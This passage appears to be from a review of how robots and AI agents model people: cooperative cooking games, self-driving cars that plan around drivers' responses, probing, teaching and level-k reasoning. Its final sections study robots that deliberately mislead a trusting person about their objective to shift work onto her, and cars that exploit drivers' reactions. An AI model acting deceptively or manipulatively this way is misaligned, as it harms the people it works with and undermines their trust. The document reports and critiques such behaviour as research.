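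AI systems had already beaten expert players at Go and StarCraft after training largely against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works because those games are competitive. If a machine plans for a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it, but in a cooperative game, a machine that plans for a perfect partner does worse when the partner makes a mistake. In one of their diagrams, the machine picks the branch where it expects 8 points, but its partner makes the wrong move and both get 1.

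In one experiment with a game set in kitchens, some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another trained with a human model, a neural network that had learned to copy recorded players from about 16 games between people for each kitchen. Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

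In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained with other agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained on human play could lead or follow. It held its course when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions. The human model used to train it was crude and predicted real people much less well than simulated ones, but it was still a better basis for training than assuming that people play perfectly.

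Laidlaw and Dragan tested several models of human behaviour on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of people playing a cooking game together. In all three kitchens they tried, the noisily rational model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. Their own method did nearly as well as a model trained on human games, although the only human play it had seen was less than three minutes from the current player. It also led to better teamwork, at least with simulated people. Surprisingly, agents that could remember their partner's earlier moves did about as well as agents that could not, so the better predictions had not yet led agents to adapt much to their partners.

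### Human data or just variety?

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for their result, that the human model helped only because its erratic behaviour exposed the agent to situations it would never have met with a copy of itself. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many different kitchens. According to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 papers have since used Overcooked to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners, and recent results tend to support the explanation Carroll and colleagues doubted.

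In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately, each with copies of itself. In one kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with each other. The researchers then trained agents that still played only with their own copies, but started practice games from situations that had come up between separately trained agents. The average score with each other rose to 140. Most of the failures had come from unfamiliar situations, so the researchers concluded that the original game is a poor test of coordination. They did not test the agents with people.

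Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, ran something close to the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their agent used no human data and trained only with copies of itself, but in a huge variety of randomly generated kitchens. Eighty people then played in one of two kitchens the agent had not seen. It outscored an agent that had trained in those kitchens with a varied population of partners, but scored lower than E3T, which had practised there with a partner whose moves were partly random. People still rated Jha and colleagues' agent as the better partner, and bumped into it less. Adapting to people may have lowered its score, because an agent that goes along with a person's poor strategy gets poor results too.

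Zhang and colleagues trained an agent in varied kitchens with partners taken from early, middle and late stages of training, and also trained it to predict what would happen next. In tests with 73 people, it outscored agents trained by five other methods, and people rated it the most adaptive. Its internal state came to reflect how skilled its partner was, and loosely tracked how much experience people said they had. With a weak partner, it tended to finish filling one pot so that at least one soup would get made. This is something like estimating β for each partner, although nobody programmed the agent to do it. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also finds, with 40 people, that practice with varied and suboptimal partners helps. Human-AI teams still generally scored below teams of two AIs.

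Training an agent with partners of varied skill does not prepare it for partners with different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent that had practised with partners of many skill levels, all of them trying to score, ignored what she was doing and added onions, which made her soups worthless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own agent, which tracks a partner's general skill but not her intentions.

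Language models have recently overtaken the specialised methods on the harder version of the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had several models write cooking agents as programs. In one kitchen where partners must settle on a convention during play, programs that Claude Fable 5.1 had written in separate sessions averaged 218 points together, compared with 23 for the best of four earlier methods. Some of the programs model how a partner will respond and change their behaviour when the partner departs from a convention. But their partners were other programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

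Unlike all these simulated partners, people learn during the game. In the studies reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from one episode to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. The scores of human-AI teams stayed the same throughout, even as the people shifted towards delivering the dishes and left more of the onions to the AI. Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt in 2019, when players learned which way an inflexible agent would walk and kept out of its path. Their own agent could not learn to take advantage of this because the human model it trained with never adapted.

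## People as agents who respond to what the machine does

A machine that predicts how people will respond to its actions can choose those actions partly for the responses they will bring. In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues developed a way for a self-driving car to do this. The car learns from demonstrations what drivers want, predicts how a driver would respond to each possible plan, and picks the plan with the best outcome for itself given that response.

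### The leader-follower model

The car needs an estimate of the driver's reward function, which Sadigh writes as a weighted sum of features:

r_H(x, u_R, u_H) = w · f(x, u_R, u_H)

The features f are things an engineer expects drivers to care about, such as speed, distance from the edge of the road and closeness to other cars. The weights w measure how much each one matters. The researchers found the weights by recording people driving in a simulator and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

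Now let u_R and u_H stand for whole sequences of actions up to the horizon, and R_R and R_H for the total rewards. The driver's best response to a plan is

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

and the car's best plan takes that response into account:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

The second formula maximises the car's reward alone. The driver's reward matters only because it determines what she will do.

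This is a leader-follower game in which the car moves first. Without that order, the driver's action would depend on the car's plan, which would depend on her action, and so on. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, use the leader-follower form to avoid this infinite regress. This form requires the odd assumption that the driver knows the car's plan in advance. To reduce the resulting error, the car carries out only the first action of its plan, observes what she does and plans again. Lazar and colleagues consider the approximation accurate in practice because of this constant replanning.

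### Differentiating through the driver

A car cannot try every possible plan, so it improves one plan in small steps, following the gradient of its reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and an obstacle model would include only this term. The second is the effect through the driver's response. It contains ∂u_H*/∂u_R, which is how her best response changes when the plan changes slightly. This derivative is awkward to calculate because her best response is the solution to an optimisation problem.

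Implicit differentiation gets around this. At her best response, no small change in her actions would raise her reward, so

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x, u_R)

This holds whatever the car plans. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as u_R changes, and its derivative with respect to u_R must be zero too:

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

Rearranging gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

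The car can calculate every term on the right-hand side from the driver's reward function. The second derivative in u_H measures how sharply her reward falls when she departs from her best action, and the mixed derivative measures how far the car's action shifts what she would like to do. A driver who cares a lot about holding exactly her present speed will respond only a little. The method needs a smooth reward function and tracks only small adjustments, so it can miss a driver's sudden switch from braking to swerving.

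### A merge in numbers

An invented example reduces the merge to two numbers. The car chooses r, from 0 (staying in its lane) to 1 (moving fully in). The driver chooses her speed h to maximise

−(h − 1)² − (h − (1 − r))²

She wants to drive at speed 1, but she also wants to slow down by as much as the car moves in. Setting the derivative to zero gives her best response, h = 1 − r/2. The implicit formula gives the same slope. The second derivative in h is −4 and the mixed derivative is −2, so her speed changes by −½ for each unit of r.

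The car's reward is r − 1.2rh, so it gains from moving in but loses more the faster she is going. If the car assumes that h will stay at 1, its reward is −0.2r and it stays out. If it counts on her response, its reward becomes

r − 1.2r(1 − r/2) = −0.2r + 0.6r²

which is 0.4 when it moves fully in. She slows to half speed, and her own reward falls from 0 to −0.5.

The gradient of the car's reward, −0.2 + 1.2r, is negative until r reaches one sixth, because edging over slightly annoys the driver without slowing her enough to help. A planner that starts with a plan to stay out and improves it in small steps will therefore never leave its lane, even though moving fully in is the best plan. A gradient-based planner has to try several starting plans or get guidance about what lies further ahead.

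If the driver does not respond, moving fully in costs the car 0.2. With a probability p that she responds, the expected reward is

0.4p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.2

so the move pays only if p is above one third. That threshold is low because a failed merge is cheap in this example. In the earlier table, where a crash cost 100 points, it was about 98%.

### What the car did, and how drivers took it

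Sadigh and colleagues' car merged ahead of a driver, whereas a planner that modelled her as an obstacle merged behind her. When given other goals, the car influenced people in other ways. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. At a four-way stop, when the designers rewarded it for letting the other driver go first, it backed up slightly.

Dragan explains that when the car backs up, the other driver can proceed more safely, so that driver's predicted best response is to go. Nobody had programmed the car to use reversing as a signal, and the planner doesn't represent the movement as an invitation. Reversing works in the model only because it leaves the other driver more room.

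The researchers then had people drive against the car in a simulator. Dragan reports that the car earned significantly more reward than one that treated the drivers as obstacles. That is good evidence that the car could change what people did to its own advantage, at least in the short run. But the reward measures the car's success, and it would rise even if the drivers resented every merge. It also doesn't show whether the influence would fade as drivers got used to the car.

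In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) studied the drivers' side of the interaction. They adapted Sadigh and colleagues' controller to a virtual-reality simulator and tested it on 20 people in pairs. Each person drove 40 merges, half against the automated car, but the researchers had told participants that the other driver would always be the other person in their pair.

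By the usual measures, the controller did about as well as a person. Collisions occurred in 3% of merges with it and 1% of merges between people. The difference was not statistically significant, but 14 collisions in all are too few to rule out a real one. But drivers spent significantly longer looking at the automated car than at a human-driven one, and they generally felt safe less often at the end of the merge.

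The cars had different colours, and 13 of the 20 drivers noticed that cars of some colours behaved differently. One complained that the green car, which was automated, "didn't know what he wanted to do". Seven of the 13 became more careful around the cars they distrusted, while five took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead. The leader-follower model gives each driver one fixed reward function, so it cannot represent a driver who starts to treat green cars differently.

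The result should not count too heavily against the model. Scarì and colleagues had to retune the weights in the car's reward for their simulator, and the new weights may have caused some of the jerky driving that people complained about. The simulator also had no mirrors, which made it harder than usual to watch another car.

### Edging forward to find out

Drivers differ, so a car that plans around one reward function will sometimes plan for the wrong driver. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), the car tests the driver to learn what kind she is. It keeps a probability b(θ_H) for each kind of driver she might be, such as attentive or distracted, and updates it with Bayes' rule after each of her actions, as the quadcopter did with β.

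A car that stays in its own lane learns little this way, because both kinds of driver carry on much as before. So the researchers gave the car a reward for becoming less uncertain. If b is its belief before one of her actions and b′ its belief afterwards, the reward is

r_R = entropy(b) − entropy(b′) + λ r_goal

The entropy of a belief, −Σ b(θ_H) log b(θ_H), is zero when the belief assigns all its probability to one kind of driver and highest when it assigns every kind equal probability. The first two terms together therefore measure the information gained in one step. The last term covers the car's ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions, weighted by λ.

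In the invented merge, suppose the car estimates a 30% chance that the driver will respond. Since this is below one third, it would stay out. But it could first nudge over to r = 0.2 and watch whether she slows to 0.9, as a responsive driver does, or stays at 1. The car loses about 0.03 on average by nudging. If her reaction shows for certain whether she is responsive, the entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero, and the car can merge in the 30% of cases where merging gains it 0.4, for an average gain of 0.12. Probing therefore beats staying out by about 0.09.

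In simulation, the car nudged into a driver's lane, braked in front of her, or inched into an intersection. The researchers then tested these manoeuvres on eight people aged 21 to 26, using a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a view from above. Each person drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a mobile phone in others. The baseline was a passive car that only avoided collisions and learned from whatever it observed.

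The probing car was better at identifying both kinds of driver. When it identified a driver as distracted, it returned to its own lane, braked less sharply in front of her, or backed out of the intersection. The p-values were below 0.0001, but they are a poor guide to how other drivers would behave because the analysis used the car's estimates from many moments in each run.

Sadigh and colleagues' model of distraction is also peculiar. They took the reward function of an ordinary driver and reduced the weight on avoiding collisions. The modelled driver still knows the car's plan in advance but cares less about hitting it, whereas someone playing a game on her phone may not have seen the car at all. The model was good enough to tell distracted drivers from attentive ones, which is easier than predicting exactly what a distracted driver will do.

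Knowing more about the driver is useful only if it helps the car drive better. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* extended the analysis to the car's actual reward and found that probing made the car more efficient. The extension covered drivers' intentions as well as their styles.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, show that passive observation can badly misjudge what a driver wants. In their simulation, a driver who wants to travel at 25 metres per second is following an automated car that starts out at 20. The passive car treats her current speed as close to her preferred speed, even though it is holding her up. After 50 seconds, it estimated her preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second, while a car that alternated between watching and probing estimated 23.56. The probing car can use its estimate to decide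 whether to slow down in front of her so that she moves to the faster lane when there is a wide gap.

All this treats θ_H as fixed during the encounter, but Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that probing might change it, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive. They had not tested whether people would tolerate being probed, and probing is riskiest with the inattentive drivers it is meant to detect.

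### Handing someone a mug

The same mathematics can describe a machine that influences a person for that person's benefit. *Implicitly Assisting Humans to Choose Good Grasps in Robot to Human Handovers* (Bestick, Bajcsy and Dragan, 2017) studied a robot that hands an object to a person who then has to put it somewhere. She chooses her grip as short-sightedly as the person with the mug in the earlier example.

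Dragan's account of the study gives the robot and the person the same reward, her comfort, but different horizons. The person considers only the present step:

u_H^t*(u_R^t) = argmax over u_H^t of r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)

The robot adds up her comfort over the whole task and chooses how to hold the object accordingly.

Suppose the robot offers her a mug with its handle towards her. The numbers here are invented. Taking the handle causes her 1 unit of discomfort now and 6 when she reaches the shelf, while taking the body of the mug causes 2 now and 1 later. Because she is short-sighted, she takes the handle, for a total of 7. If the robot turns the mug so that reaching the handle causes 4 units now, she takes the body instead and her total falls to 3, though she is still just as short-sighted.

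A robot that modelled her as a perfect planner would have no reason to turn the mug, because it would expect her to take it by the body whichever way it was offered. The robot could compensate for her limited planning because its model of her included it. The robot also needs to know where she wants to put the mug and what she finds comfortable. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues had the robot learn a person's comfort costs by offering objects in different positions and observing how she took them, much as the car learns about a driver by nudging into her lane.

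### Charging the car for inconvenience

The car and the driver have different goals, unlike the robot and the person with the mug. A planner that predicts people's responses well can use those predictions to cut people off. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that selfishness did little harm when cars just stayed out of everyone's way. As cars get better at exploiting people's responses, the objective that designers give them matters much more.

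Sun and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards. They add a courtesy term to the car's own cost:

C_R = C_self + λ_c × max{0, C_H − C_alt}

C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost she could have had in an alternative situation. The car incurs a penalty for making her worse off than in that alternative, but gets no reward for making her better off. The researchers base this asymmetry on prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more than gains.

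In the invented merge, moving fully in leaves the driver 0.5 worse off than if the car stayed out. The car's net gain is therefore 0.4 − 0.5λ_c, and it merges only if λ_c is below 0.8. Sun and colleagues' simulations followed the same pattern. As λ_c rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged ahead, so the driver braked less. When the driver started slightly faster, the selfish car still cut in front of her, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind.

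It is less obvious which alternative the courteous car's behaviour should be compared with. The researchers tried three: an empty road, a car that does everything it can to help the human driver, and a car that carries on as it was. In a lane change, all three give the same result, because she keeps her speed in each case. The results differ when she wants to turn right in front of a car coming from her left. Compared with an empty road or a perfectly helpful car, going first inconveniences her, so the courteous car gives way. Compared with a car that carries on as before, going first does not inconvenience her, since she would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car goes first. Choosing the alternative therefore means deciding who has a right to the road, which cannot be derived from the mathematics.

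People seem to drive with something like this courtesy term. When Sun and colleagues fitted models to recordings of real traffic, including courtesy brought the predicted paths significantly closer to the actual ones. But courtesy depends on modelling the other driver's preferences correctly. If a car underestimates how much she dislikes braking, it will inconvenience her more than it calculates.

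### Longer foresight and more drivers

A driver in the leader-follower model never tries to change the car's plan, although she often has a reason to. In the invented merge, if the driver could make the car predict that she would hold her speed at 1 whatever happened, the car would stay out and her reward would be 0 instead of −0.5.

Fisac and colleagues keep the leader and follower but have the leader commit to only one step at a time. Their high-level planner looks five seconds ahead in steps of half a second. At each step the car moves and the driver responds to that move alone, with some randomness. She also considers how her response will affect the rest of the encounter, including what the car will do next. The model no longer requires her to know five seconds of the car's plan in advance, and it keeps the car from assuming that she will simply fit in with that plan.

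Solving the simplified game in advance gives a value V for each situation, an estimate of the reward still to come. A second planner handles the detailed driving over the next half-second and maximises

R_R = Σ r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + V(final state)

V gives this planner the longer-term guidance that the gradient lacked in the invented merge. In one simulation, the car approaches a slower driver in the left lane. V is high just behind her because she may move over to let the car pass, so the car closes in. If she does not move, it changes lanes and overtakes.

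A driver being tailgated might not see this as an improvement. Fisac and colleagues reply that solving the game does not by itself make a car aggressive, since a designer can include other people's comfort and safety in its reward. In this simulation, the car's reward included a target speed higher than the driver's and a preference for being ahead of her.

Neither approach deals well with several drivers at once. Fisac and colleagues limit their method to pairs because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Lazar and colleagues wanted automated cars to rearrange whole stretches of traffic so that the automated cars could travel close together, for example by slowing down in front of people to make them change lanes. But each automated car still plans around its influence on one driver and treats all the others as moving obstacles whose actions are fixed.

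### Learning the response from data

A neural network can also predict responses without a reward function, by learning P(u_H | x, u_R) directly from recorded traffic. This avoids assuming that drivers maximise anything or know the car's plan, and the predictions can cover many vehicles at once. The 2025 work on conditional prediction by simulation and the 2026 INTERACT planner both take this approach. It helped INTERACT with lane changes but not with the mixed scenes.

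Learned predictors therefore avoid the problem of having only one driver, and partly avoid the problem of fixed rewards, since the network can learn whatever variety is in the recordings. They are less useful for manoeuvres that drivers rarely make. Few recordings show a car backing up at a four-way stop to let someone else go, so a network has little basis for predicting what the other driver would do. A reward function still gives a prediction, because the other driver will want to get across safely even when a car does something strange. Whether that prediction is right depends on how that driver interprets the reversing.

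## People who reason about the machine

A driver who sees a self-driving car back up at a four-way stop has to decide whether it is giving way, making room to turn or malfunctioning, and she will act differently in each case. People form beliefs about a machine's goal, and some act to change the machine's model of them.

### Reading a robot's intentions

Dragan models a person's inferences about a robot in the same way as a robot's inferences about a person. The person expects the robot to act more or less rationally, so each action makes her more confident in the goals that would explain it:

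new b_H(θ_R) ∝ exp(R_R(x, u_R; θ_R)) × b_H(θ_R)

Here b_H(θ_R) is the probability she assigns to the robot having goal θ_R, and R_R is the reward she thinks its actions would bring if it had that goal.

A robot with this model can choose movements that make its goal obvious. Suppose two bottles stand close together and an arm is reaching for the one on the right. With invented numbers, a direct reach has a probability of 60% if the goal is the right-hand bottle and 50% if it is the left-hand one, so an observer who started out undecided becomes only 55% confident that the goal is the right-hand bottle. A reach that swings out to the right is less likely than a direct reach for either goal, at 30% and 5%, but it makes her 86% confident. Dragan reports that people recognised an arm's goal sooner when it exaggerated its movement in this way.

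A strategic person also considers how the robot will interpret her movements. When a driver speeds up to close a gap, she is partly showing a self-driving car what sort of driver she is. The car's designers may have allowed for drivers who do this, and she may suspect that they have. This reasoning can in principle go on forever, so designers have to decide how much of it to model.

### How many steps ahead people think

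Level-k models cut the reasoning off after k steps. A level-0 player chooses without considering the other side, for instance at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player, and so on.

In the merge where each side loses 100 points in a crash, a level-1 driver thinks the car is equally likely to merge or wait. She would average −48.5 points by keeping her speed and 0.5 by braking, so she brakes. The same calculation leads a level-1 car to wait. A level-2 driver expects the car to wait, so she keeps her speed, while a level-2 car predicts that she will brake, so it merges. If these two meet, they crash. A level-3 car would predict that the driver will keep her speed, so it would wait. From level 1 upwards, each extra level reverses the choice, so reasoning more deeply does not in itself make the car safer,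 and the car has to judge correctly how deeply the driver is reasoning.

Most people seem to stop after one or two steps of reasoning about what others will do. In matrix game experiments that Trey Hedden and Jun Zhang published in 2002, people tended to start by assuming that their opponent would not anticipate them, and only gradually learned to expect it from an opponent who did. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey, adds that people with enough experience of similar games tend to learn their way to an equilibrium, but that in an unfamiliar game they would have to reason their way there, which is often too complicated to be plausible. The survey gives the example of a sign on trucks, "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you", which spells out one step of reasoning about another driver.

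A machine cannot measure someone's level once and rely on it afterwards. Georganas, Healy and Weber, in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found that people's levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games. In another family, a person's level in one game had almost no correlation with their level in the next. Direct tests of strategic intelligence generally did not predict people's levels. A driver who thinks two steps ahead at a junction may therefore not think ahead at all on a slip road.

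### Imitating people or outguessing them

Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, tested how much of this reasoning is worth including. In their game, three players use coloured chips to move across a board towards a goal. Two proposers each offer to trade chips with the third player, the responder, who can accept at most one offer. The proposers can see the responder's chips but not each other's, so each has to guess what the other will offer.

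The researchers fitted several models to 268 games between people. The simplest, in which a proposer considers only her own options, predicted offers better than random guessing. Including her reasoning about the responder improved the predictions, and including her reasoning about the rival proposer improved them again. Adding her reasoning about how the rival reasons about her made no significant difference. This last comparison was not quite fair, because training the most complex model took too much computation, so the researchers used settings from a simpler one.

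Ficici and Pfeffer then built two kinds of agent to play as proposers against 59 new people. Emulators made the offer that a person was most likely to make, according to their model. Best-response agents used the model to predict the rival's offer, then made the offer with the highest expected gain for themselves. The table compares the best agent of each kind with human proposers across 45 starting positions.

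| Proposer | Offers accepted | Proposer's total gain | Responder's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 24.9 | 1,693 | 1,851 |
| Best emulator | 25.9 | 1,739 | 1,870 |
| Best best-response agent | 15.2 | 1,575 | 572 |

The agent that tried to maximise its own gain earned less than the one that just copied people. A true best response could not do worse on average, so the maximising agent's model must have been wrong. Ficici and Pfeffer trace the error to the model of the responder, which overestimated how often people would accept greedy offers. The emulator used the same model, but it had also learned from human play to leave something for the other side, so it rarely made the offers that the model was wrong about.

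But imitating people worked only when the model included their reasoning about both of the other players. The two emulators with simpler models earned 574 and 1,325, less than any of the best-response agents.

### When people teach

In a negotiation, a player may want to hide her intentions. Someone who wants a robot's help has reason to think about its beliefs to make her intentions clear, and she may act less efficiently so that it learns more.

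*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a person and a robot, now often called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, R(x, u_R, u_H; θ), but only the person knows θ, which describes what she wants. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities by watching her. Its objective is always to maximise her reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it brings her coffee rather than trying to get coffee for itself.

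Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as an expert would if no robot were watching. Dragan contrasts this with teaching. If θ* is what the person really wants, then

u_H^expert = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ*)

u_H^teacher = argmax over u_H of P(θ* | x, u_R, u_H)

The expert does the task as well as possible, while the teacher makes the right answer as easy as possible to infer.

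In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a person steers a robot around a grid with two peaks of high reward. Later, the robot will start from a random place and have to find its own way. An expert goes straight to the higher peak and stays there, so the robot learns where that peak is and little else. A teacher visits both peaks, which earns less reward during the demonstration but gives the robot a much more accurate map.

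A smaller example shows when teaching is worth the sacrifice. A person wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching an expert would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

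Making one of each brings her 1 + 50 = 51 over the two rounds, and making two staples brings her (2 + 90)(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than two staples when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, better than two paperclips when θ is below 51/92. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly one half. So when a robot expects her to act like an expert, doing so is not always her best response.

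Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in the grid task on 500 randomly chosen reward functions, and the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned best when it assumed a moderate value of β. It learned nothing from the demonstration when β was near zero, and when β was very high, it expected the same perfect path for many different reward functions, so the teacher could not show it which one was hers.

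The people in these tests were simulated. The theory also assumes that the person and the robot can agree in advance on the best pair of strategies, as though designers could program both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible and leave open how two independent players would coordinate.

A robot that expects a teacher can also misread an expert who isn't teaching. If someone goes straight to the higher peak and stays there, the robot might conclude that there is no second peak, because a teacher would have shown it. An ordinary learner would remain unsure about the rest of the grid.

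### When the robot has to teach

Sometimes the robot has the information that the person lacks. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot arm clearing a table together over three rounds. The arm could not lift the farther of two bottles while it was full of water, and it might knock a bin off the table when it reached for the nearer one. The person knew neither of these things at the start. The number of objects cleared in a round depended on what both of them did:

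| | Person clears cups | Also moves bin | Also moves bin and empties bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot waits** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Robot takes nearer bottle** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Robot takes both bottles** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

An earlier model assumed that people either adopt the robot's whole plan or carry on as before. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose partial adaptation. After the robot takes an action, the person learns the right response to it with probability α, but learns nothing about the robot's other actions.

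They set α at 0.9. If the robot tries to take both bottles in every round, its expected reward is 0 in the first, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the second and 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 in the third, for a total of 7.56. Waiting in every round would bring only 6, so the robot does better by failing on purpose in the first round to show the person what the arm cannot do.

A robot that assumes complete adaptation expects the person to learn everything from any failure. So it starts with the nearer bottle, which earns 1 instead of 0, and expects a total of 8.56. But she learns nothing about the other bottle's weight when a bin is knocked over. Ten people played with this version and were not asked what they had learned. When the robot tried for both bottles in the second round, six of them did not empty the bottle.

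The study had 60 participants. Teams with the partial-adaptation robot cleared 42% more when the robot had to guess whether the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked the person after each round and told the robot the answer. People learned more slowly than the model assumed, with 73% emptying the bottle in the second round, but all had learned by the third. In simulations of other tasks, the advantage shrank as the number of rounds grew, because people eventually learn everything.

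### Trust and the missing plate

The table-clearing robot gives up reward to correct a person's false belief, but a robot whose goals differ from the person's may earn more reward by creating a false belief.

Losey and Sadigh compare four models of a person who may not know the robot's objective, θ_R. A fully informed person knows θ_R, and the two sides play a Nash equilibrium. A freely teachable person will accept any objective the robot chooses to convey. The other two models describe a person who has a belief b about θ_R and maximises her expected reward:

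u_H* = argmax over u_H of E_{θ∼b}[R_H(x, u_R(θ), u_H; θ_H)]

Rational and trusting people differ only in u_R(θ), what a person thinks a robot with objective θ would do. A rational person realises that the robot takes her belief into account when it plans, whereas a trusting person assumes that it acts as if she already knew its objective.

In the plate-carrying example, the robot and the person each get one point for every plate on the table at the end. The robot loses θ_R u² points for carrying u plates in a round, and the person loses θ_H u². The robot's true θ_R is 0.2 and the person's θ_H is 0.25. If the robot carries two plates in each round, it scores 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 and the person scores 4. If the robot carries one plate and then stops, and the person carries two in one round, the robot scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and the person scores 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

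| Model of the person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Freely teachable | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, no idea of θ_R | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational, confident that θ_R is low | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

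The trick works because the trusting person takes a single plate to mean that θ_R is at least one third. A second plate adds one point but raises the penalty for carrying from θ_R to 4θ_R, so a straightforward robot brings it whenever θ_R is below one third. If she started with no idea of θ_R, her average estimate becomes 2/3, and she takes over the carrying. Even if she had been confident that θ_R was low, her estimate would rise to 0.43, which is still above one third.

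The rational person works out which robots would gain from the trick. A robot gets 3 − θ_R if it carries one plate and leaves the rest to her, and 4 − 8θ_R if it carries them all, so it gains from the trick whenever θ_R is above 1/7. A single plate could come from a robot with any θ_R between 1/7 and 1. If she had no idea beforehand what θ_R was, her average estimate is 4/7, and she carries the rest anyway. If she was confident that θ_R was low, a single plate is not enough evidence to raise her estimate above one third, so the robot gains nothing by holding back.

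### A misleading robot that helped

In Losey and Sadigh's simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table towards a goal. Both wanted the table to reach the goal but disliked effort. The robot that modelled the person as trusting began by pulling the table the wrong way. The simulated person concluded that the robot strongly disliked effort, and took over most of the pushing. This robot used more effort in total than robots that treated the person as fully informed or freely teachable, but the table ended up closest to the goal, and both the robot and the person did better by their own objectives.

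This does not show that people are better off when robots mislead them. The simulated person initially estimated the robot's θ_R at about 0.1, when the true value averaged 5. She was relying on a robot that had little incentive to help her, so at least some of the change in her belief was a correction. In the plate example, where nothing needed correcting, the trick halved her reward.

The advantage also depended on the person learning from the robot's actions. When she never changed her estimate, or assumed that the robot would keep doing the same thing, the misleading robot could do worse than the others because it had dragged the table backwards without any benefit. Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot unsure of someone's trust should assume that she learns quickly, since it will then make fewer of these misleading movements.

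They also ran a study with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to keep a simulated pendulum upright on a moving cart. A virtual robot pushed the cart too. In half the trials it helped throughout. In the others it started by unbalancing the pendulum, to get the person more involved. People then spent significantly more of the time controlling the cart, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it.

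In both conditions, the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright. On a seven-point scale, people's agreement that this was the goal fell from 5.6 with the helpful robot to 3.45 with the other one. Their confidence that they understood its goal hardly changed, so they had misunderstood the goal without noticing.

The rise in involvement is limited evidence for the trusting model, because a falling pendulum needs more correcting whatever the person believes about the robot. The robot also followed a simple rule inspired by the model and did not track anyone's beliefs. Losey and Sadigh see a use for such behaviour in rehabilitation, where patients often let a machine do too much of the work. A therapist might approve of the extra effort, but the patient would still misunderstand what the machine was doing.

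### Is it worth modelling this much?

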